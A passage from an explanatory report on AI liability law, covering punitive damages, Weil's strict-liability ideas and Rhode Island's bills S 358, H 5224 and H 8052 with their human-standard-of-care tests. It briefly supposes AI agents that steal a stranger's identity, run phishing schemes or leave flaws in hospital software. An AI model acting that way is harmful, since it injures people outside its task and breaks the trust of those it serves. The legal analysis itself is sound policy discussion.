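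Because the margin is so large, many claims for punitive damages should be easier to assess than an ordinary dispute about breach. A jury does not need precise figures to condemn a company that ignored its own staff's warnings to save a trivial sum. But experts disagree so widely about catastrophic risk that, as the example shows, the same conduct could be sensible on one estimate and reckless on another. Judges also have to consider the defendant's conduct when they review an award, because in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) the U.S. Supreme Court made its reprehensibility one of the main tests of whether punitive damages are unconstitutionally high.

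A legislature could avoid this by abolishing punitive damages when it introduced strict liability. Under Weil's proposal for punitive damages for near misses, the jury would not have to decide how badly the developer behaved, but it would have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

### Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358

The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, which Senator Victoria Gu introduced in February 2025, would have avoided several of these problems by judging the AI system instead of the developer. Gu described the bill as narrowly focused on accidental harms, when an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025). Existing law would still cover a criminal's deliberate misuse of a model.

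The House version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as large modifications of them. It would have made developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model when the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" did it. The bill would not have covered injuries like Adam Raine's, because he was using the chatbot himself.

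This approach works best for theft, fraud and other deliberate wrongs. If an AI agent steals a stranger's identity, a court can apply the ordinary law of theft to its behaviour without asking how the developer tested it. Theft requires intent, but the bill let the jury infer intent if it would infer it from the same behaviour in a human, and barred developers from arguing that AI systems have no mental states. In cases like Weil's phishing example, the bill would have removed the question of the developer's care from the trial.

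Accidents are harder because the court needs a standard of care for the machine. The House bill gave the developer a defence if the model met the standard "applicable to humans who perform the same function." Courts already know a good deal about what to expect of people in jobs an AI system might do, such as reading X-rays or driving a truck. They can judge whether a competent radiologist would have noticed a tumour much more easily than whether a careful developer would have tested its model for another six months.

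No human comparison exists for a system that watches ten thousand computer networks at once, since no person does that. Even where there is a human equivalent, AI systems make different mistakes. Suppose radiologists would miss 300 of 10,000 tumours and an AI system misses only 100, but a competent radiologist would have caught 40 of those 100. The system fell short 40 times if the court looks at each scan separately, but on its overall record it missed a third as many tumours as the radiologists would have. The wording suggests that courts should look at the particular act, but they would probably have to settle this themselves. A human standard also becomes too lenient if AI systems improve so much that matching a careful person is no longer impressive.

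The exception for conduct that the user or a company modifying the model could have anticipated also left courts to judge what those parties could have foreseen. A developer might therefore have weakened a victim's claim by warning users that its agents sometimes steal.

The bills made little progress. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) records that a committee recommended holding the Senate bill for further study in March 2025, and lists the bill as dead that June. Its summary of the bill describes the same test and defences as the House version.

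A House successor, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), followed in February. It dropped the thresholds for computing power and cost and extended the rule to injured users. A developer would have been liable "regardless of the degree of care" it took, unless the system's conduct resulted from negligence by the user or by a company that had modified the system. Courts would have had to decide how carefully people should supervise AI agents, another standard that hardly exists yet.

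The 2026 bill also turned the human standard of care into an absolute defence, even against claims under existing law. For example, a coding agent might leave a flaw in a hospital's software that a competent programmer might also have missed, after its developer had learned that the agent often made this mistake and ignored a cheap fix. Under ordinary negligence, the developer could be liable for ignoring the fix. Under the bill, it would owe nothing if it proved that the agent had worked as carefully as a human programmer should. The bill was meant to make developers liable without fault, but here it would have protected a careless one. The defence was also unclear because it referred to a "covered model," a term the new version no longer defined.

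In March 2026, a committee recommended holding this bill for further study too (BillTrack50), and Castro (2026) lists it among the session's failures in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did*. The legislature did pass a law requiring operators of AI companions to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. In a later negligence case, a jury could treat a company's failure to meet those requirements as evidence that it did not take reasonable care.
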